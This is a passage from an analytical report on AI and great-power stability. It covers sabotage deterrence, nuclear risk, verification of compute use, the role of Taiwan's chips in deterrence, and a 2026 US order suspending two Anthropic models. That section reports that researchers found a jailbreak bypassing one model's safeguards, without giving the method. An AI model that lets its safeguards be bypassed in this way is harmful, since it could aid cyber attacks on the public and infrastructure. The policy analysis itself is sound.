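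Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three RAND researchers, soon criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr makes their case most fully in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which a government should attack, and doubts its spies could tell when a rival had reached it. A state that reached superintelligence quickly enough might be able to block the attack. Worst of all, in his view, the two governments would watch each other with a suspicion "verging on paranoia", ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

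Mazarr adds that MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas mutual assured destruction kept the peace during the Cold War because neither side could gain by doing so. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter sabotage. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to stop the leader's.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply in AI Frontiers to RAND's criticism, argues that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rival technology and prepare attacks on it as part of their job. It also assumes that Chinese analysts understand the strategic importance of AI as well as American ones do. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The reply treats sabotage as self-defence, arguing that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war.

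This answers doubts about whether states would prepare for sabotage, but not about when they should carry it out. Calling a bid for dominance an act of war helps little if nobody can distinguish it from an ordinary attempt to build a better model. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes.

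A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close to dominance. Suppose also that spies would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if it were, and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 per cent

Even with fairly good intelligence, about two alarms in three would be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that posed no such threat, but waiting for certainty might mean waiting too long.

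Sabotage could still become common. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game and finds that both sides end up sabotaging each other, and that the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. MAIM may therefore be more convincing as a prediction of how states will behave than as a way to keep them safe.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive advanced AI?

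In a 2025 chapter in the collection by Perry World House and RAND, Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To do that, it would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Suppose a rival had 100 such targets and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one survived would be

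1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

No leader could even be sure of the 99 per cent, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. Fearon thinks AI could improve the simulations without giving anyone a good way to check them.

The other side could also respond. It could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its movements at random. It could hide missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, if AI made the oceans transparent, and it could deliver its bombs in other ways if missile defence became nearly perfect. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. In an extreme case, a state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory in advance.

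Fearon uses North Korea to show how little economic size matters once a country has a secure nuclear force. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. On this view, explosive growth driven by AI would not allow either the United States or China to conquer the other. In the model's terms, war would be so destructive that no loss of power would justify starting one.

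Fearon's argument is strongest when a nuclear power is defending its own territory. He accepts that AI could help a state to take land from a country without nuclear weapons, or land that a nuclear power cares less about. Some countermeasures would also be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city, for example, could go off by accident or be stolen. AI might also make a first strike seem somewhat more likely to succeed. Fearon doubts this would lead to a planned attack, but in a severe crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike.

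### What leaders believe, and how fast AI advances

Leaders act on what they think AI can do, and they may be wrong. In the same Perry World House and RAND collection, Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs and expectations about AI matter more for stability than how quickly it actually advances. Even if a disarming first strike is impossible, a government may attack if it thinks its rival will soon be able to carry one out.

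Other research at RAND supports the emphasis on beliefs. The main finding of *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash), quoted in the newsletter Import AI, is that a state is most likely to attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and think that whoever is first will stay ahead. A state in the lead might also attack to protect its advantage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises in which participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive responses. Participants don't bear the consequences of their choices, so the exercises are better evidence of how they reason than of what a president would do.

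So far, neither government seems to hold the most dangerous combination of beliefs. Mazarr reports that American officials expect to stay ahead, and that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and use it better. In that case, China would rather steal American research than destroy it.

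Those beliefs could change. The American analyst Jacob Stokes has already argued that if China came close to AGI first, Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres involved, possibly before China reached it. A state at war may also treat commercial data centres as fair targets even when the war is not about AI. In March 2026, during such a war, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

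Mueller advises leading states not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. AI companies often have an incentive to exaggerate it, because bold predictions attract investment. A forecast meant for investors could alarm a foreign defence ministry as much as a secret weapons programme would.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster progress would make war more or less likely. Kreps argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a quick and fairly open transition would shorten this period, and that once AGI existed, governments could use it to predict how others would interpret their actions. She assumes that governments can observe signs of progress such as test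 results and compute use.

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is dangerous. Companies in a close race cut corners on safety, and he points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to one another faster than people can stop them. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and doctrines, but a major AI advance might change the military situation within weeks.

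Kreps and Brundage are largely concerned with different causes of war. Kreps's argument is about private information, which openness can reduce. The commitment problem remains even when both sides have all the facts, and in the model a sudden fall in power leads to war when a slower fall of the same size does not. Openness could even make war more likely if a government learned from it that it was about to fall far behind. Kreps's case therefore depends more on openness than on speed, and a fierce race discourages openness. Her estimate that AGI was 15 to 30 years away also looks too long given the progress in 2026, which has been much closer to what Brundage expected.

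Mazarr questions whether power will shift suddenly. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to make new weapons. If he is right, the change in any one year may be too small to justify an attack. But recursive self-improvement could make the steps follow each other so quickly that they look like a single jump.

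### Resilience and restraint

A government that fears a preventive attack can make its AI industry harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The aim is to "ride out" the transition to AGI rather than to win the race or slow it down. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower became safer once its nuclear forces could survive a first strike.

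Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has much in common with Rideout. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect society more broadly against AI-assisted attacks and loss of control. Its AI companies could spread out their data centres, conceal some of them and keep spare capacity.

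Resilience works even if the two governments don't trust each other, and protecting a data centre doesn't directly threaten anyone. But the money must be spent up front, and a company racing its competitors may not want to pay for duplicate sites. An attacker can also look for whatever remains unprotected, such as a power line or a key researcher. And resilience does nothing to reassure a rival that fears what the leader will do with its AI, and if anything removes the rival's last means of stopping the leader.

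*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. The paper identifies two main obstacles. First, breaking a promise that would seriously harm the country today may do it little harm once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Second, even a sincere government may change its aims when it gains more power, or voters may replace it.

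Many of the usual ways to make a promise believable work badly here. A government can spend money to show good faith, but one with aggressive plans would gladly spend as much to avoid an attack until it was strong enough to carry them out. A public promise puts the leader's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be strong enough to do so.

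Patell and Guest find more promise in costs that a government recovers only if it keeps its word, such as assets placed in escrow. In the earlier model, the rising state could gain 0.1 units per period after the first shift in power by cutting its payments from 0.4 to 0.3. That gain is worth 1 in total, so a deposit worth more than 1 would make its promise credible. But if AI made the rising state so strong that it could safely stop paying altogether, it would gain 4, so the deposit would have to exceed 40 per cent of the total value of the prize. The holder of the deposit would also have to be beyond the reach of the most powerful state in the world.

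The United States could instead try to make the feared actions impossible. For example, developers could train their models to refuse any request that would violate another country's sovereignty, and include this rule in their published guidelines for model behavior. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a foreign government could not easily check whether there was a secret model without the rule. Even a model that followed the rule might help invent something that people could use as a weapon.

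Patell and Guest conclude that if everyone is certain the United States will gain overwhelming power, it is very hard for the United States to prove that it will use that power with restraint. In practice, a rival would be unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will gain it, and whether the United States would misuse it. The rival might also expect to catch up later. Partial reassurance could then be enough to make waiting look better than an attack that carries a serious risk of nuclear war.

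### Can the United States slow down only if China does?

Slowing AI development would give governments more time for all these measures and spread any shift in power over a longer period. In *We must pace the frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the company's argument that the United States can safely slow its own AI only if controls slow China's as well.

How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on both countries' speeds. If the lead is worth L months of progress at the normal rate, and China and the United States advance at r and s times that rate, the lead lasts for

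L / (r − s) months

The table assumes a lead of six months, the upper end of the estimate from before the latest controls.

| China's speed | US speed | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Complete pause | 6 months |
| Normal | Half | 12 months |
| Three-quarters | Half | 24 months |
| Half | Half | The lead lasts |

The calculation supports a modest version of Amodei's claim. The United States can slow down indefinitely and stay ahead only if China slows down too. But it could work at half speed for a year without help from controls if it were willing to use up its lead. That might be enough time to fix a particular safety problem, though probably not to solve alignment in general.

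A slowdown in American AI development would also slow China somewhat, even without controls, because Chinese developers would have less to copy through distillation or published research. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Chinese companies also do original research and some would see an opportunity to overtake their American rivals.

China might also have its own reasons to slow down. In a RAND model, the decision to speed up or hold back is a trade-off between the perceived advantage of being first and perceived risks such as losing control of the AI. If Chinese leaders took those risks seriously, the two governments might be able to agree on limits. Root similarly finds that adding such shared risks to the game can create conditions for cooperation.

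An agreement would need inspections that neither side could easily cheat. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that this is difficult because civilian and military AI look almost the same. Inspectors would therefore have to examine software and data that companies and armed forces want to keep secret. Brundage suggests counting compute instead. A chip can perform only so many operations a second, so if a country can show what most of its chips were doing, it has little capacity left for secret work.

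The accounting of chip use would have to be very thorough. If a country had a million H100-class chips and could account for 95 per cent of their running time, the unexplained time would be equivalent to 50,000 chips running continuously. That would be enough to repeat the 2.8 million chip-hours of training behind DeepSeek's V3 in 56 hours. Training a 2026 frontier model would take far longer, which would give inspectors more chance to notice.

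Controls could help bring about such an agreement or make it harder to reach. A slower American advance reduces the shift in power that China has to fear, but Beijing can see chip controls much more easily than it can tell whether American laboratories have slowed down. It may conclude that Washington is using safety as an excuse to lock in its lead. Brundage proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on verified compliance with safety standards, possibly with a way to switch the chips off remotely if a country left the agreement. China would then have a reason to slow down, and the United States would have to show that it was following the same rules.

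## Does dependence on Taiwan's chips deter an attack on Taiwan?

Taiwan's chips make a war more expensive for everyone, but they are probably a small part of what restrains China. China claims the island as its territory, and in a war it could lose most of its trade with rich countries and much of its navy. The United States is also weakening whatever protection the chips give by keeping the best ones from China and moving production to Arizona.

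The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea in his book *Silicon Shield* (2001). People now use "silicon shield" for three separate claims: that China won't attack because it needs Taiwan's chips, that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them, and that the chip plants would be useless to a conqueror.

### What the world would lose

Taiwanese companies make over 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the share made in Taiwan at 97 per cent and called it a strategic weakness, the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reported. AI chip production, including packaging, depends almost entirely on TSMC.

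Bloomberg Economics produced the best-known estimate in January 2024, putting the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion. The table shows its estimates of lost output in the first year.

| Scenario | World | Taiwan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War that draws in the United States | 10.2% | 40% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Year-long blockade of Taiwan | 5% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 3.3% |

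Bloomberg's war scenario assumes that Taiwan's chip production stops, that the United States and its allies cut off most trade with China, and that shipping and financial markets suffer too. The loss of chips therefore accounts for only part of the estimated cost. Rhodium Group isolated the chips more clearly in 2022, when it estimated that a blockade could cost companies that rely on them up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue. That figure excludes sanctions and any military response, and it isn't comparable with Bloomberg's because it measures revenue rather than output.

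Both estimates predate most of the AI boom. According to the Council, Taiwan's goods exports to the United States rose from $111 billion in 2024 to $198 billion in 2025, so the American loss would probably be larger now. But a cut-off would stop American compute from growing without reducing it much at first.

### Does China's need for the chips restrain it?

Chinese factories use many ordinary Taiwanese chips in phones, cars and appliances, and losing them would hurt those industries. Fear of losing the most valuable chips deters Beijing much less, because American rules already stop TSMC from making leading-edge AI processors for China's big technology companies, and Beijing can expect to be denied them even if it keeps the peace.

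By attacking Taiwan, China would mainly risk losing its trade with the United States, Europe and Japan. That risk would remain even if Taiwan made no chips, but it depends on whether those governments would accept their own losses from cutting China off.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has warned since 2025 that export controls could give China a reason to want Taiwan's chip plants destroyed. If advanced AI brings decisive power, and American companies can buy Taiwan's AI chips while Chinese companies can't, a war that wrecked the plants would hurt the United States more than China in the race for AI.

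This argument holds only if AI becomes far more powerful than it is today, since a modest commercial advantage would not be worth losing a sixth of China's output. Even then, the gain would come slowly, because the United States would start with a large lead in compute.

### Would the United States fight for the chips?

Taiwan's government encourages Washington to see the island as essential. In November 2026 Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States can't win the AI contest with China without Taiwan, which he called an "indispensable" partner. In its reply, the State Department discussed trade rather than defence, praising Taiwan's economy and welcoming TSMC's investment (quoted in China Money Network, *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race*, 2026). The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits Washington to supply Taiwan with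 defensive arms but doesn't oblige it to fight.

American forces couldn't save the chip supply by fighting an invasion, which weakens Lin's argument. Taiwan imports about 95 per cent of its energy, and its stocks of natural gas last less than two weeks, so the chip plants could stop even if no missile hit them. Washington therefore has a strong economic reason to prevent an invasion but a much weaker one to join the war after it starts. The economic reason to intervene is stronger in a blockade, because the plants would survive and breaking the blockade would restart supply.

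American support for Taiwan is older than the island's chip industry. The United States signed a defence treaty with the government in Taipei in 1954 and helped it withstand a Chinese bombardment of its outlying islands in 1958, almost thirty years before TSMC was founded. Washington had political and military reasons to defend Taiwan then, and most of them remain.

Lyle Goldstein, who favours a more restrained American foreign policy, thinks chips could have too much influence on whether the United States defends Taiwan. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) warns that TSMC's factories in Arizona could come to look like a "large bribe" for American protection. He argues that the United States shouldn't risk war with a nuclear-armed China over chips when China cares far more about the island. This is an argument about what Washington should do,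 but his worry makes sense only if economic ties might draw the United States into a war.

### What would a conqueror get?

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force. Its plants need constant contact with foreign suppliers for materials, spare parts, software and repairs. ASML can also disable its lithography machines remotely, as Bloomberg reported in 2024. China probably could not make leading-edge chips in captured plants for years, though it might restart some older production lines, study the machines and pressure engineers who stayed.

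In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its chip plants if China invaded, to make certain that China couldn't use them. Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, told legislators in 2022 that destroying them was unnecessary because TSMC couldn't operate without foreign equipment.

This claim has the best evidence of the three, but the deterrent it describes works only on a government that wants to use the plants. It would not stop a government that wants the territory or one that would be content to see its rival lose the chips.

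### The 2026 trade deal and the tariffs

The US government wants more of the chips made at home. In a January 2026 deal, it agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion of credit.

The deal also protects companies that build American chip plants from tariffs imposed on national-security grounds under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law. Supply Chain Dive reports that such a company can import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying these tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times after the plant opens. If the plant can make 100 units, the company can import 250 while building it, then make 100 and import 150. Taiwan would still supply 60 per cent of those later 250 units. The American 40 per cent matches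 the share of Taiwan's chip supply chain that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said he wants to move to the United States.

Much of the deal remains unsettled. A wider trade agreement reached in February was still pending in late May, according to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open*. The general tariffs lost their legal basis, and on 24 July Washington replaced them with a 10 per cent duty on certain Taiwanese goods under another law. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reports that Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the new rate wasn't final.

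Washington has so far spared most AI hardware from tariffs. In January it put a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced chips but exempted those bound for American data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, as a result, $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) cites a technology trade association's study that put the cost of ending it at $90 billion a year. The association has an interest in a high figure, but a tariff on these chips would still fall mostly on America's own AI companies until other plants can make them.

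In September Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing. Taiwan had already asked Washington to settle its duty-free quotas before any such tariff took effect.

### How much production has moved?

TSMC first planned to spend $12 billion in Arizona. On 4 December 2026 it added $100 billion to an earlier pledge of $265 billion and began work on its fifth plant there (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). The campus may eventually have 12 plants, including at least two for packaging.

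Production is far behind the pledges. TSMC's first Arizona plant has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, and its second should begin 3-nanometre production in 2027, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC started early work on its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona only in April 2026. Until packaging plants open, buyers of AI processors made in Arizona will still depend on Taiwan to package them.

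The City of Phoenix expects about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips to be in Arizona when the announced plants are complete. President Trump has predicted that 40 to 60 per cent of chipmaking will be in the United States by the end of his term in January 2029 (TechNews, 2026). That looks very unlikely for advanced chips, because TSMC's construction schedule already ran beyond 2030 even before its last two pledges.

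Taiwan's government has allowed the expansion while trying to limit it. In July it let TSMC transfer $20 billion to its Arizona subsidiary. After TSMC raised its pledge that month, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026), the Cabinet said it would work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan. Cheng has called Lutnick's 40 per cent goal unrealistic.

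### The sums before and after

A small model shows how these policies could change China's decision. Suppose taking Taiwan is worth 100 to Beijing and an attack succeeds with probability p. The attack is then worth

100p − T − K + R

where T is the cost of the fighting and the lost trade, K is what China loses when Taiwan's chips stop, and R is what Beijing gains from America losing them. China attacks if the total is above zero. Let T be 50, and let p be 80 per cent if the United States stays out and 20 per cent if it fights. All the numbers are invented.

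| Situation | Chance US fights | 100p | K | R | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China can buy the chips | 60% | 44 | 10 | 5 | −11 |
| Same, AI twice as valuable | 60% | 44 | 20 | 10 | −16 |
| China cut off from AI chips | 60% | 44 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Same, AI twice as valuable | 60% | 44 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Half of America's supply also moves home | 60% | 44 | 4 | 5 | −5 |
| Same, US less willing to fight | 50% | 50 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

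Export controls weaken deterrence by reducing what China would lose by attacking Taiwan. While China can buy the chips, better AI gives it more reason to protect the plants. Once China is cut off, better AI makes it more appealing to deprive America of the chips.

Moving production to the United States leaves China less to gain by wrecking Taiwan's plants, which makes an attack less attractive by 5 in the table. But it may also make Washington less willing to fight. If the chance of American intervention falls by more than about eight percentage points, an attack becomes more attractive overall.

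Moving chip production to Arizona would make the United States less willing to fight for Taiwan, but how much less depends on the type of attack. Suppose losing Taiwan's chips would do the United States 30 units of harm, and that fighting would save 10 per cent of the supply in an invasion but 70 per cent in a blockade. Saving chips then adds 3 units to the benefit of fighting in an invasion and 21 in a blockade. Moving half the supply to Arizona cuts these to 1.5 and 10.5. The move would therefore hardly change the case for resisting an invasion, but could make the United States noticeably slower to break a blockade.

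Making chips at home could also leave the United States better able to fight. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Washington doesn't want a lack of chips for its weapons to keep it from fighting over Taiwan.

### Why politics and military strength matter more

In the model, lowering China's chance of success by eight percentage points would offset the whole effect of the export controls. Most Taiwan specialists give the military balance and politics at least that much weight. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in 2023 that Beijing's decision would depend on those factors and that access to chips was secondary.

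China's public statements support him. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows force if Taiwan secedes, if a major event would lead to secession, or if peaceful unification becomes impossible. None of these conditions is economic. In a 2022 white paper, the government said it preferred peaceful unification but wouldn't renounce force. When Washington and Taipei announced their trade deal in January 2026, China's foreign ministry objected that the deal treated Taiwan like a sovereign state. Nothing in these statements suggests that Beijing's claim to Taiwan depends on who makes the world's chips, though public statements don't reveal private calculations.

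Invading Taiwan would be militarily difficult. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, CSIS, 2023) describes 24 runs of a war game simulating a Chinese invasion. China failed to conquer Taiwan in most runs, but the United States usually lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China's failure depended on Taiwan resisting and American forces joining quickly. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi had told his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this didn't mean he had decided to do it.

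Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a reason not to rely on the threat of economic losses to prevent a war. President Putin attacked even though Europe was Russia's main gas customer and Western governments had threatened severe sanctions. He may have expected a quick victory and a weak response, so the case suggests only that such threats deter little when a leader cares intensely about a territory and expects to win it with few losses.

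Chips matter most if China chooses a blockade, in which each side would try to outlast the other. China could relax a blockade if the economic damage grew too great, and the chip plants would still be working, which would give foreign governments a reason to save them. But Taiwan's ability to hold out would depend first on fuel and food. Larger stocks of natural gas would keep both its cities and its chip plants running, so they might protect the island better than keeping production of the newest chips in Taiwan.

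## Do economic controls on AI strengthen or weaken alliances?

The United States needs its allies' help to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China. In June 2026, it also issued an order, which lasted 18 days, cutting those allies off from two of the most capable American AI models. No alliance broke, but governments learned that Washington could take away within hours AI they relied on, and few can afford more than partial protection against this.

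### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards meant to make it safe for the public. Mythos lacks some of them, so Anthropic offered it only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. On 12 June, days after Fable's launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

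Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it demand licences where it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks both uses were new. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights, as controlled technology, and it had long advised that using software over the internet was not an export. And the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner.

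War on the Rocks reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had no authority to issue the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Its November rule on rented chips does not rely on the theory that access to a model is an export.

The stated reason was fear that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models for cyber attacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The immediate cause was that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the White House about the problem, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

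The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a demonstration that found only a few minor software flaws, all already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Many security experts agreed on that point, according to Kahn, and more than 100 cyber and technology-policy experts signed a letter saying defenders needed both models.

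Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but this claim comes from a single source. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of a more serious danger than the jailbreak Anthropic saw.

Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Anthropic said the organisations that could use it were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos and Fable. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right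 to reimpose the licence requirement.

### Was the order aimed at allies?

French politicians from the far left to the far right treated the US export-control order on Anthropic's models as proof that Washington could cut Europe off. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a "kill switch" aimed at allies. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone. When the company refused, they used export controls, which apply to foreigners, because no other law offered a quick way to stop it. Americans lost access to the models too.

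Christakis still thinks nationality was a poor test of danger. The order stopped a French hospital's security team from using the models but did not apply to an American criminal. He also cites a former US official who found it "absurd" that Washington let companies sell advanced chips to China while barring Canadians from using a leading model in the United States.

The 26 June exemption weakens Christakis's defence of the order. For the next four days, selected American organisations could use Mythos while allied governments' cyber defenders could not. Those defenders had lost access under the original ban, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). They included Canada's cyber defence agency, which had been using Anthropic's most advanced model through a partner programme (Geist, 2026).

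Britain had asked for an exemption, but The Next Web reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Washington chose to readmit Americans first, though it may not have intended to harm its allies.

### Did governments change their plans or only their language?

The European Commission said that export controls should not discriminate against partners (The News International, *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision*, 2026). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg Government, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*,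 2026).

Most of the spending governments pointed to predated the order. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* notes that Carney had launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy on 4 June. Britain announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware at London Tech Week, apparently just before the order. When peers asked about the ban in the House of Lords on 16 June, the minister cited that plan and an existing £500 million fund for British AI companies.

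The European Union may have gone further. It had planned four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI processors each. Xinhua reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke in November of seven, at a cost of about €30 billion. The June order may have helped win support for the larger number, but European governments had other reasons to want more compute.

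Britain's early access to American models seems to have got worse. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. In September, Anthropic reportedly declined to give the institute Mythos 5.1 to test before launch, although similar American bodies received the model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

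The US government can also limit foreign access without a formal order. In late June, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model to a small group of vetted partners. Allies can challenge a published rule or ask for an exemption, but they have much less to contest when a company privately agrees to delay a launch.

### Why chip controls need allies, and who pays

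The United States cannot by itself keep China from making advanced chips, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the essential machines. The American controls of October 2022 at first bound mainly American equipment makers, which feared that foreign competitors would take their Chinese customers. In early 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to help. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which are a generation older than the extreme-ultraviolet machines the Dutch government had already kept from China.

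These controls cost the toolmakers less than they feared, at least at first. In their financial years ending in 2024, China accounted for 36 per cent of sales at ASML, 37 per cent at the American company Applied Materials and about 44 per cent at Tokyo Electron. Chinese factories were buying older machines that the rules still allowed, partly to stockpile them before the rules tightened. A ban on those machines would hurt allied companies far more than the existing controls have.

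A government that joins a control pays for it in lost sales but shares the benefit with every other member of the coalition. It will join if

b + s + t ≥ c

where b is its own security benefit, s is any compensation, t is the penalty it avoids by joining, and c is its cost. Suppose a control is worth 100 to the whole coalition but only 10 to one small member, which would lose 15 in sales. It won't join unprompted. Washington can close the gap by offering 5 in compensation or by threatening a penalty of 5. The threat costs Washington less, since it pays nothing if the ally gives in. But it also gives the ally's companies a reason to replace American parts, so that the same threat won't work next time.

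In practice, Washington has relied mostly on threats and exemptions. In December 2024 it extended its authority over foreign-made chipmaking tools but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted their own controls. South Korea received no exemption, and the same rules reduced Samsung's sales by restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory to China.

Samsung and SK Hynix also own large memory plants in China that need American equipment. In 2025 Washington announced that it would end their standing permission to import that equipment, then approved imports for 2026 only. Annual approvals give Washington leverage over South Korea, an ally, each time they come up for renewal.

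Allies may also face retaliation from China. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared that the owner was moving technology and production to China. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers in several countries ran short of simple chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. Nexperia doesn't make AI chips, but a government considering tighter limits on ASML would have to expect similar retaliation.

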